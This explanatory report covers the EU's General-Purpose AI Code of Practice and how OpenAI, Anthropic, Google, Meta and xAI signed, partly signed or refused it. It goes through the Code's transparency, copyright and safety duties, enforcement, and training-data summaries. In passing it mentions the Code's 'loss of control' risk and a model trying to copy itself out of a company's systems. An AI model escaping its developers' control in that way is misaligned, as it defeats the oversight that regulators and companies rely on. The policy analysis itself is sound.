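# How frontier AI companies responded to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025, and what their responses showed

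## What the Code asks and what a signature does

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that make large AI models and offer them in the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the legal duties it spells out began to apply. Among the main Western developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed one of its three chapters, and Meta refused to sign.

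The duties come from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. They bind any company that places a model on the EU market, whether or not it signs the Code. Signing changes how a company proves that it complies and, to some degree, how the regulator treats it.

The Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can do many kinds of task, and other firms can build them into their own products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The chapter applies to any company that offers such a model to Europeans through an app, a download or a cloud service, wherever the company has its headquarters, according to the Commission's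 *General FAQ* on its guidelines for model makers.

Article 53 of the Act, as currently published on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, gives every maker of a GPAI model four duties. It must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. It must tell businesses that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect opt-outs by rightsholders. It must also publish a summary of the content it trained the model on. Makers of free and open-source models can skip the documentation, unless the model carries systemic risk.

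Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The law presumes it for any model whose training used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate other models. A company may argue that its model poses no such risk despite its size, but the Commission decides. The *Article 55* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists further duties for companies that provide these models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

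The law covers all of that in four short clauses, which leave open which risks to test for, how good a test has to be, who should run it and when the regulator sees the results. In EU law, "harmonised standards" usually supply such detail, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply. The Act lets companies rely on a code of practice until a standard for GPAI models exists. The Code gives them less legal protection than a standard would, because under its own terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

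### Who wrote it, and the two shorter chapters

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model makers, academics, rightsholders and AI safety experts, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Nine of the thirteen led work on the Safety and Security chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a prominent voice on catastrophic AI risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the nine wrote that the Commission had appointed them nine months earlier.

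The Code also needed a formal finding that it was adequate. The Commission gave its opinion on 1 August 2025, according to the CADE Project's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, also confirmed the Code.

Two of the three chapters, Transparency and Copyright, apply to all GPAI models and add detail to Article 53. The Transparency chapter consists mostly of a standard form. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory completes the form for each model with details such as its architecture, training data and energy use, keeps it for ten years, and gives businesses that build on the model the information they need within 14 days of a request. Under the Copyright chapter, a signatory's web crawlers may not bypass paywalls and must obey machine-readable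 opt-outs such as robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should not access. The signatory must also take technical steps against infringing outputs and give rightsholders a way to submit complaints.

A separate 2026 code, with its own signatories, covers the labelling of AI-generated content. The European Commission links that code to Article 50 of the Act.

### The Safety and Security chapter

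The third chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is by far the most demanding, with ten commitments set out in 40 pages. It applies only to models with systemic risk, and so to a small number of companies.

A signatory has to examine four named risks for each such model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
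- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers

The company must look for other risks too, for instance to fundamental rights or public health, but it cannot leave these four out.

The company describes its method in a Safety and Security Framework. For each of the four risks, it defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It describes the safeguards that each tier requires and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. It also explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin in case tests understate what the model can do or users get around the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not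 proceed. It must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

The chapter lets each signatory choose and justify its own level of, say, bioweapons capability above which it may not release a model. It sets no fixed level for everyone. This closely resembles the frontier safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, that several developers had already adopted voluntarily to manage dangerous capabilities. The Code adds a requirement to send the regulator, the AI Office, an unredacted copy of the Framework and every later version within five business days of the company approving it, along with a changelog of what changed and why.

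Outside evaluation is a bigger step. Before release, qualified evaluators with no financial dependence on the company must test the model alongside the in-house team. They should have adequate time, and the chapter gives 20 business days as enough for most tests. Where appropriate, they also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A company can skip outside evaluation if the new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must count the missing tests as added uncertainty. Companies could often use this second exemption, because the field of outside evaluators "is still developing", as the European Commission (2025) acknowledged in its guidelines.

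After releasing a model, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it. The company may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, as long as they follow some basic rules of conduct. It ordinarily cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

The company sends the AI Office a Model Report with all the relevant test results, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. In the report, the company explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It also describes the safeguards and their limits.

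Under Commitment 7, a company must create this report before it places the model on the market, but under Measure 7.7 it only has to give the AI Office access "by the time" it does so. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it does not have to include the full test results. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the regulator has those results. Summaries of the Code differ on the deadline, and the overview at artificialintelligenceact.eu gives it as "prior to release", which is stricter than the chapter. The chapter also does not require the company to wait for the AI Office's approval before release.

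On security, each signatory names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders and a non-state group of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The chapter counts AI models among possible insiders, since a model might try to copy itself out of the company's systems. The company also has to plan for "other expected threat actors" as its models grow more capable, though the chapter does not name foreign intelligence services. A model less capable than one already free to download is exempt from the security commitment.

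The Code's deadlines for reporting a serious incident run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

A signatory must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove commercially sensitive material.

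### What a signature changes

To sign the Code, a senior executive fills in a form and emails it to the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* for would-be signatories, a company can sign or withdraw at any time, although the Commission asked existing developers to sign before 1 August 2025. If the text of the Code changes, the Commission will invite signatories to sign the new version.

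In return, the company gets a known route to compliance. The European Commission promised in its guidelines that, for signatories, it would focus on checking whether they adhere to the Code. It also promised them "increased trust", which is hard to value.

A company that does not sign must show that it meets the same duties by "alternative adequate means", which the Commission then assesses. It must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares what the company does with what the Code contains. It also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

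The Code therefore also matters to companies that refused to sign it. They can depart from it, but the most obvious way to defend doing so is to go through the Code point by point. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

Companies may also sign individual chapters. The Commission says that a company that opts out of a chapter loses only the benefits for the duties that chapter covers. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's page on the Code, says that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and so has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright some other way.

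### Dates, powers and fines

The Act's duties for GPAI models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes account of the 2026 amendments to the Act, still lists the 2025 and 2026 dates.

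For the year without enforcement, the Commission promised that the AI Office would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they did not carry out every commitment at once. (One set of the Commission's answers says the AI Office "will not consider" such companies to have broken their commitments, while another says it "will not necessarily" do so.) This promise was worth less than it sounds, because the Commission could not take enforcement action against non-signatories that year either. Signing would matter legally mostly from August 2026, when enforcement was due to start.

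Since then the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a company to reduce a risk or pull a model from the market, and impose fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission's access to a model can include the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and everything the company's own employees can access. In urgent cases it can block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings. It has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, though steps in an investigation restart that period. The Commission describes these powers as a fallback for when technical talks with a company are not enough, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

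Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million ceiling applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists the grounds for a fine, and breaking the Code is not among them. A signatory that ignores a commitment risks a fine only if it thereby breaches the Act or fails to comply with a formal demand from the Commission. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take commitments under a code into account, but its guidelines say only that commitments a company has implemented "may" count as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances.

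### One model, two companies

Suppose two American companies are each training their first model above 10^25 operations. Both realise on 4 January 2027 that they will cross that threshold, and both plan to release their models on 1 March. One has signed the whole Code and the other has signed none of it.

| Date in 2027 | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| By 18 January | Notifies the Commission of the model | Does the same |
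| By 15 February | Approves its Framework, then gives the AI Office a full copy within five business days | Has no set document to produce, but needs some method for assessing and reducing systemic risk |
| Before 1 March | Completes the full risk assessment, with outside evaluators; fills in the documentation form; has a copyright policy; appoints a representative in the EU | Tests the model and reduces its risks by methods of its own choosing; prepares documentation and a copyright policy; appoints a representative in the EU |
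| 1 March | Publishes the training summary; gives the AI Office the Model Report or an interim version | Publishes the training summary; owes the AI Office an account of its measures, with no set format or day |
| By 22 March | Delivers the full Model Report, if it sent an interim one | Has no equivalent deadline |
| By 1 September | Updates the Model Report, if the model has changed and is still among its most capable | Answers the AI Office's requests as they arrive |

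The 15 February date applies if the signatory notifies the Commission on the last permitted day. The Framework is due within four weeks of that notification and at least two weeks before release, and in this case both limits fall on the same day.

Suppose that on 10 May each company discovers that someone has stolen its model's weights. The AI Office regards such a theft as a serious incident whether or not the company has signed. The signatory has until 15 May to send its first report. The non-signatory must report "without undue delay", and if it takes until the end of the month, it will have to justify the delay to the AI Office.

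A company that doesn't sign the Code formally has fewer deadlines to meet, but it has to guess what the AI Office will accept and may not find out until after its model is on sale. Whether this is less of a burden than signing depends on how many questions the AI Office asks.

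## Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sign in full

OpenAI was the first of the three to announce that it intended to sign, on 11 July 2025, a day after the Commission published the Code. Its announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, made signing conditional on the AI Board approving the text as it stood, which guarded against a late rewrite by the member states. The Board confirmed the Code, and in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI described itself as the first US company to sign.

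OpenAI used most of its July announcement to launch a campaign for AI infrastructure in Europe. The campaign included bids to join the consortiums behind the EU's planned "gigafactories" (very large data centres), a version of ChatGPT for Estonian secondary schools, and start-up funds that OpenAI would help governments raise. OpenAI wrote that regulation had too often taken "the limelight" in Europe and that it was time to "flip the script". It also urged the EU to consider how EU rules affect the supply of energy and training data, which was the closest it came to mentioning copyright.

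Anthropic, the company behind Claude, followed on 21 July with a shorter statement that focused much more on safety. Anthropic wrote that the Code's mandatory Safety and Security Frameworks "build upon" its own Responsible Scaling Policy, first published nearly two years earlier. It welcomed the Code as a baseline for the transparency it wanted from the whole industry.

Anthropic mainly asked for flexibility. It had revised its own policy several times as it learned from using it, and wanted the Code to stay open to similar changes. It cited a recent revision to its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections for more dangerous models, that clarified which attackers the standard has to stop. The Code leaves less room for that kind of revision, because it sets a minimum list of attackers to protect against and requires signatories to explain each change to the AI Office.

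Google waited until 30 July, just before the Commission's deadline for existing developers, and seemed reluctant to sign. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at its parent company Alphabet, wrote in Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final text was better than the early drafts, but he still feared that the Act and the Code would slow AI in Europe. He singled out "departures from EU copyright law", steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. Google still signed every chapter, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025).

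The worry about trade secrets has some basis. The AI Office receives an unredacted Framework and detailed test results, although companies can leave sensitive material out of the public versions. The basis for the worry about approvals is less clear, because no signatory needs the AI Office's permission to release a model, though outside testing could delay a launch by some weeks. Google did not explain which parts of the Copyright chapter it thought went beyond EU law.

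### How much of the Code was new to them

OpenAI and Anthropic both presented the Code as a continuation of their existing work. That is fair for the basic method, since each already had a policy that set capability thresholds and tied safeguards to them, but the Code changed who gets to check the results.

OpenAI, for instance, pointed to its system cards, the public reports it releases with major models on what they can do and which risks it tested for. OpenAI decides what goes into these cards, while the Code's Model Report goes to a regulator and includes samples of the raw results. OpenAI also pointed to its Red Teaming Network of outside experts who try to make its models misbehave. The Code requires such experts to be financially independent of the company.

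Neither company's announcement mentioned the Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents to a regulator or its requirement to test for harmful manipulation. Of the four risks that every signatory must examine, Anthropic named only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google listed none of its own safety practices, so readers can't tell from its announcement how much it expected to change.

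### Pressure from Brussels and Washington

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had little to lose by signing in July 2025, since the AI Act would bind them anyway and they could withdraw at any time. Refusing had a more obvious drawback, because the AI Office would ask them more questions. Signatories could also expect smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, although the Commission's guidelines do not guarantee this.

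OpenAI probably had another reason to want good relations with the AI Office. It released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days after the duties began, so the duties applied to the new model immediately.

By 1 August the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, Bertuzzi reported. Taken literally, the accusation is wrong, since Meta refused and xAI signed only one chapter. It makes more sense as a complaint about incentives, since companies that refused faced closer scrutiny and most of those with a lot at stake were American. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not mention their government's view in their announcements, so it is hard to tell how much it influenced them.

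### The official list

The French developer Mistral had signed before Google did, and Microsoft was about to sign, according to MLex. The Commission's first official list, released on 1 August, had 26 names, including Amazon, IBM and the German start-up Aleph Alpha, according to Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The signatories have since set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently.

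The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 and 21 by September. All the large developers remained, but eight small organisations were no longer listed: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One company, AI Studio Delta, had joined.

The Commission gives no reason for the departures, and the eight do not seem to have explained them publicly. Perhaps they never needed to sign. A firm that only builds products on other companies' models has no duties as a model maker, so it has no compliance to demonstrate by signing, and enforcement was about to begin. None of the eight appears in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a Trinity College Dublin tracker of models for which the Act requires a public training summary. That is weak evidence, though, because Dweve and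 Open Hippo are also missing from it and both remained on the Commission's list.

### The safety frameworks

For several months, the signatures had little visible effect on the companies' published safety policies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, compared those policies with the Code in *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025). Anthropic's policy dated from 14 May and OpenAI's from 15 April, both before the Code came out. Google had updated its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September. The AI Office may have seen more than the published policies, because signatories must give it their full Frameworks.

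OpenAI published its summary on 28 May 2026, almost ten months after the duties took effect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as its framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The company's older policy, the Preparedness Framework, remains in place, and OpenAI (2026) still calls it "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

The new framework covers the Code's four risks and sets three tiers of capability for three of them. In cyber offence, for example, a model reaches the top tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the middle tier if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high until it has added more safeguards. It also reviews every six months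 whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models.

In other places the framework does less than the Code requires. OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring a model after release catches influence operations better than testing it beforehand. That may well be true, since such operations depend on how people use a model at scale, but the Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks. OpenAI also describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement.

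OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" input from outside experts, while the Code normally requires independent evaluation before release. It also gives no estimate of when its models will reach the next tier, although a signatory's full Framework has to include one. All of these gaps could be smaller in the version the AI Office holds.

The Code also requires a company to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. OpenAI makes its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes", responsible for complying with the Code. OpenAI does not say whether that board could stop a release.

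OpenAI gave a fuller account of its compliance in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July, two days before enforcement began. Much of it repeats the list from a year earlier: system cards, the Red Teaming Network, the Preparedness Framework, and the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The main additions for the Code are the Frontier Governance Framework and work with the US and British governments' AI testing bodies. OpenAI describes the Code as a framework for "transparency, safety, and security" and leaves out copyright, the subject of one of the Code's three chapters. It doesn't mention training-data summaries either.

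### GPT-5 and the missing training summaries

The omission was awkward because critics had been asking about OpenAI's training data for a year. The Act itself requires companies to publish a training summary, on a template from the AI Office, whether or not they signed the Code.

GPT-5 was one of the first major models to fall under it. In August 2025 Maximilian Henning reported for Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet, that GPT-5 appeared to have neither a training summary nor a copyright policy, according to *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data* (2026). In December, *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), from the European digital-policy think tank Open Future, complained that Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's newest models also lacked a meaningful summary. OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their data in the documents accompanying each model. In March 2026,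 neither company had yet published a summary that followed the template, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press.

OpenAI published its summaries just as the Commission gained the power to fine it. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, although the model had been on the EU market since 23 April. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. OpenAI has published more summaries since then, including the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September.

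None of this settles the dispute over GPT-5. The GPT-5.2 summary doesn't cover GPT-5, since it applies to GPT-5.2 and later releases, and OpenAI states that GPT-5.2 is not a modification of an earlier model. The AI Accountability Lab lists no summary for GPT-5, but it doesn't list the model as missing one either.

The GPT-5.5 summary is seven pages long and gives few details. OpenAI reports the template's top size bands, which are more than 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. In the section for the most relevant domain names crawled, OpenAI lists only kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources. Asked whether it has commercially licensed content from rightsholders, it ticks "Other" and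 describes its partnerships in general terms.

OpenAI is more specific about opt-outs. It says its crawler, GPTBot, respects robots.txt and does not try to get around paywalls. The company also says it uses a US government list of piracy sites to help decide which websites to exclude. Its help page, *EU AI Act*, includes a form for complaints about the company's compliance with the Copyright chapter.

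The other companies' summaries have similar faults. The AI Accountability Lab grades each one from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness, using a method its researchers set out in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (7 August 2026) reported that no company had named the specific websites it crawled and that most had not stated which version of Common Crawl they used. The lab's researchers found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's summary pages only by accident.

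The AI Accountability Lab also criticised Google for covering whole families of models with one document, even where the models differ significantly. Anthropic publishes a separate summary for each model, which the lab preferred, but is vague about when it collected its data. The lab concluded that most companies were trying to "box-tick" their way out of the duty. The grades alone can't prove that motive, but they do show that better answers are possible. Pleias, a small developer that also signed the Code, received an A+ on both counts for one of its summaries.

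The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That week it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It chose companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered its informal questions, but the Commission did not name them. The Commission has separately questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

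By December 2026 the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries, up from 39 in early August, partly because of new models. The table shows how many summaries the lab found for the six largest model makers that signed in full, including those it has not yet graded.

| Company | Summaries found | Transparency grades | Usefulness grades | Models thought to lack a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
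| Anthropic | 9 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Microsoft | 20 | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| Amazon | 1 | C+ | C+ | 1 |

OpenAI's four include GPT-5.6 Sol, even though its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna has a summary. The AI Accountability Lab acknowledged that one summary might legally cover both if Sol is only a variant of Luna, but it treated them as separate models because both are powerful enough to carry systemic risk. Other entries on the lab's list of missing summaries may be open to similar arguments, and the lab calls the list preliminary.

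The lab counts 46 models with missing summaries, all from companies that signed the whole Code. This is weak evidence against the signatories, because the lab has evidently searched their models more thoroughly than those of other companies. Alibaba and Baidu, for example, are missing from the tracker, although in August the lab had named both among the Chinese developers with recent models and could find only one Chinese summary, from MiniMax.

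## Meta refuses and xAI signs one chapter

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the Code, Meta announced that it would not sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the Code created legal uncertainty for model developers, went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", and would throttle frontier AI in Europe. In the post, which the financial news site TipRanks quoted at length, he also cited a letter from 44 large European businesses asking for a delay.

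Kaplan did not name any measure that Meta objected to, and the company doesn't seem to have named one since. Anyone who wants to test the claims has to guess which parts of the Code they refer to.

### Meta's objections

The complaint about legal uncertainty is partly right. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and some of its text is hard to interpret. In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code came out, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to read just one of the ten safety commitments, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. According to the report, Measure 8.1 most needed clarification. Under that measure, companies divide the responsibility into four kinds: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

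Refusing to sign doesn't remove the uncertainty, though, because Meta must still comply with the Act, which is much vaguer than the Code. Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that the Commission published its guidelines for model makers on the same day as Kaplan's post. The guidelines answered some open questions, such as which models count as general-purpose, but Meta still didn't sign. Meta could argue more persuasively that signing turns vague duties into specific promises that the Commission can check. That is a real disadvantage, but the Commission can't fine a company merely for breaking the Code.

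Kaplan's claim about scope is stronger for some of the methods the Code requires than for the risks it covers. The four risks that every signatory must examine fit well within the Act's definition of systemic risk, which, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains, covers harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Article 55 of the Act also requires companies to test their models and reduce risks, but it doesn't mention the Code's requirements for financially independent evaluators, free access for researchers after release, or a "healthy risk culture" that signatories must promote.

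The Copyright chapter also goes further than the text of the law, for instance on infringing outputs and complaints from rightsholders. ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* also mentions a request that companies not train on pirated material, although that is arguably part of obeying copyright law.

It is debatable whether any of this goes "far beyond" the Act, since the Code is meant to fill in details that the Act leaves open. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) described the Code as non-binding guidance for demonstrating compliance. On that view, the Code can't really overreach, because companies can comply in other ways. The Commission doesn't seem to have replied to Kaplan point by point, but it said the same about non-signatories in general.

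In practice, companies may have less freedom than that. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers, wrote in December 2026 that the AI Office expects companies to sign the Code or to comply with "its three chapters another way". If that is accurate, the AI Office measures companies against the Code even if they refuse to sign it. Kaplan's complaint would then be stronger, but Meta would have gained little by refusing.

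### Open models

Meta may have been worried about open releases. In 2025 it let people download the weights of its Llama models and run them on their own computers, which makes parts of the Safety and Security chapter hard to comply with. A company can't withdraw a model from people who already have a copy. Users can remove the safeguards, and the company may never hear about a serious incident. To satisfy the chapter, the company would have to show before release that the risks were acceptable even without most of its usual controls.

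This worry is reasonable, but it applies mostly to the Act, whose open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Meta would have to assess and reduce the risks of its most powerful open models whether or not it signed the code.

Meta has also become less open since then. By October 2026 it had released the weights of a fairly small model, with 30 billion parameters, but kept its flagship closed (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). That month it released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, without saying whether it would publish the weights. That choice probably matters less for Meta's obligations under the Act than Constantin claims, because Meta says Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work, and a model that capable almost certainly carries systemic risk. If openness was Meta's main reason for refusing the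 Code in 2025, that reason is now weaker, but Meta still hasn't signed.

### The effect on Europe and the businesses' letter

Kaplan predicted that the Code would throttle the "development and deployment" of frontier models in Europe and stunt European companies that build on them. Meta's own record is evidence against the prediction about deployment. Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model in its new series, in April 2026, and its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives 8 April as the date it put the model on the EU market. The rules didn't keep the model out of Europe, though they may have slowed the release or changed the product in ways that outsiders can't see.

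The effect on development is harder to judge, since nobody knows which models companies would have built in Europe under looser rules. Companies that build on other firms' models may even gain from the Code, because signatories to its Transparency chapter agree to give them information about those models.

The letter from the 44 businesses gives Meta only weak support. Kaplan listed Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP among those asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act. These companies are better known for using AI models than for making the kind the Code covers. Asking for more time is also different from rejecting the rules. The French developer Mistral also wanted a two-year delay, which the Commission refused, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Mistral then signed the whole Code.

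Businesses eventually got some of the delay they wanted. For example, Uuk reports that some organisations that use high-risk AI systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights from 2 December 2027. The Act originally set that duty for August 2026. The duties for makers of GPAI models still began on schedule.

### xAI's partial signature

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, announced its decision on 31 July 2025, two days before the duties began. It wrote that it "supports AI safety" and would sign the Safety and Security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and said that the other parts contained requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", as Stieffatre reported in *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*.

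xAI thus accepted the longest and most demanding chapter and refused the two short ones. For the four duties in Article 53, it has to make its own case to the AI Office.

| Duty under Article 53 | Help that xAI turned down | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | A standard form | Little, because the documents are for the AI Office |
| Information for businesses that build on the model | The same form and a 14-day deadline for requests | Little, because the information is for those businesses |
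| Copyright policy | Specific rules for crawlers, outputs and complaints | A statement that xAI respects opt-outs |
| Summary of training content | None, because all companies use the same template | Summaries for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 |

The Transparency chapter is mostly a form, so it is hard to see how it could be profoundly detrimental to innovation. xAI may have disliked particular questions, or the duty to keep the form for ten years, but its statement wasn't that specific.

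The copyright complaint is easier to understand because the chapter adds to what the Act requires. But the duty to respect opt-outs comes from the law itself, so it applies to xAI whether or not the company signs the chapter.

### Why copyright drew the complaints

Google made a similar complaint about copyright, although it signed every chapter. Copyright was the only subject that both xAI and Google singled out. Meta's statement was too general to show which duties it objected to most. Nobody publicly rejected the idea of testing models for dangerous capabilities. Google's complaint about slow approvals may refer to safety testing, but Google did not say so.

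The most likely explanation is that the copyright rules threatened the companies' businesses more than the safety rules did. Several developers already had safety policies similar to the Code's, and the Safety and Security chapter lets each company choose how much risk is acceptable. Copyright rules limit the data a company can collect, and anything it discloses might help rightsholders sue it.

xAI has also fought over training data in the United States. It is challenging a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training datasets. On 18 November 2026 it asked a federal appeals court to overturn a judge's refusal to block the law temporarily, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The court had not published a decision ten days later.

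Still, public statements don't reliably show what companies wanted. Campaigning against rules on bioweapons looks worse than campaigning against rules on copyright, so a company that disliked both might mention only copyright.

### What Meta and xAI published later

Neither company had changed its position by September 2026, when the European Commission's list still omitted Meta and showed xAI as having signed one chapter. However, Maynard reports in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that xAI's training summary for Grok 4.5 states that the company has not signed the Code. xAI is probably referring to the Copyright chapter, since it adds that it respects opt-outs directly instead.

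Meta and xAI have both published training summaries, which the Act requires of all providers of general-purpose AI models. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press listed xAI, along with OpenAI and Google, as a leading developer that had published none. But xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) is dated 8 July, six days before the model's EU release, whereas OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 came three months after release. xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, updated its summary on 12 August, the day it released Grok 4.6 in the EU.

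In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard reports that Meta had filed its summary for Muse Spark when Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had filed nothing on the official template. Maynard attributes most of these differences to timing, because older models have until August 2027. That later deadline doesn't cover Anthropic's Fable 5, which came out in 2026. On this duty, at least, whether a company had signed the code was a poor guide to how promptly it complied.

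Readers learn little from the summaries. Meta and xAI both report the largest size band for text, images, audio and video, and both tick all six types of data source, including user data, as OpenAI does for GPT-5.5. The AI Accountability Lab found a more serious gap in xAI's summary, where the section on removing illegal content describes no relevant measures and doesn't mention child sexual abuse material.

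Meta has published a safety report on Muse Spark under its own policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta found elevated chemical and biological risks and added safeguards before release, according to PulseAugur's AI-written digest, *Meta AI releases Muse Spark safety report*. This broadly resembles what the Code requires, but Meta decides what the report covers and has not promised the AI Office a Model Report.

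xAI has made that promise. It also published a Risk Management Framework in August 2025, which deals with malicious use and loss of control. The AI Office should have a fuller version, along with a Model Report for each Grok model that carries systemic risk. Outsiders can't check whether it does.

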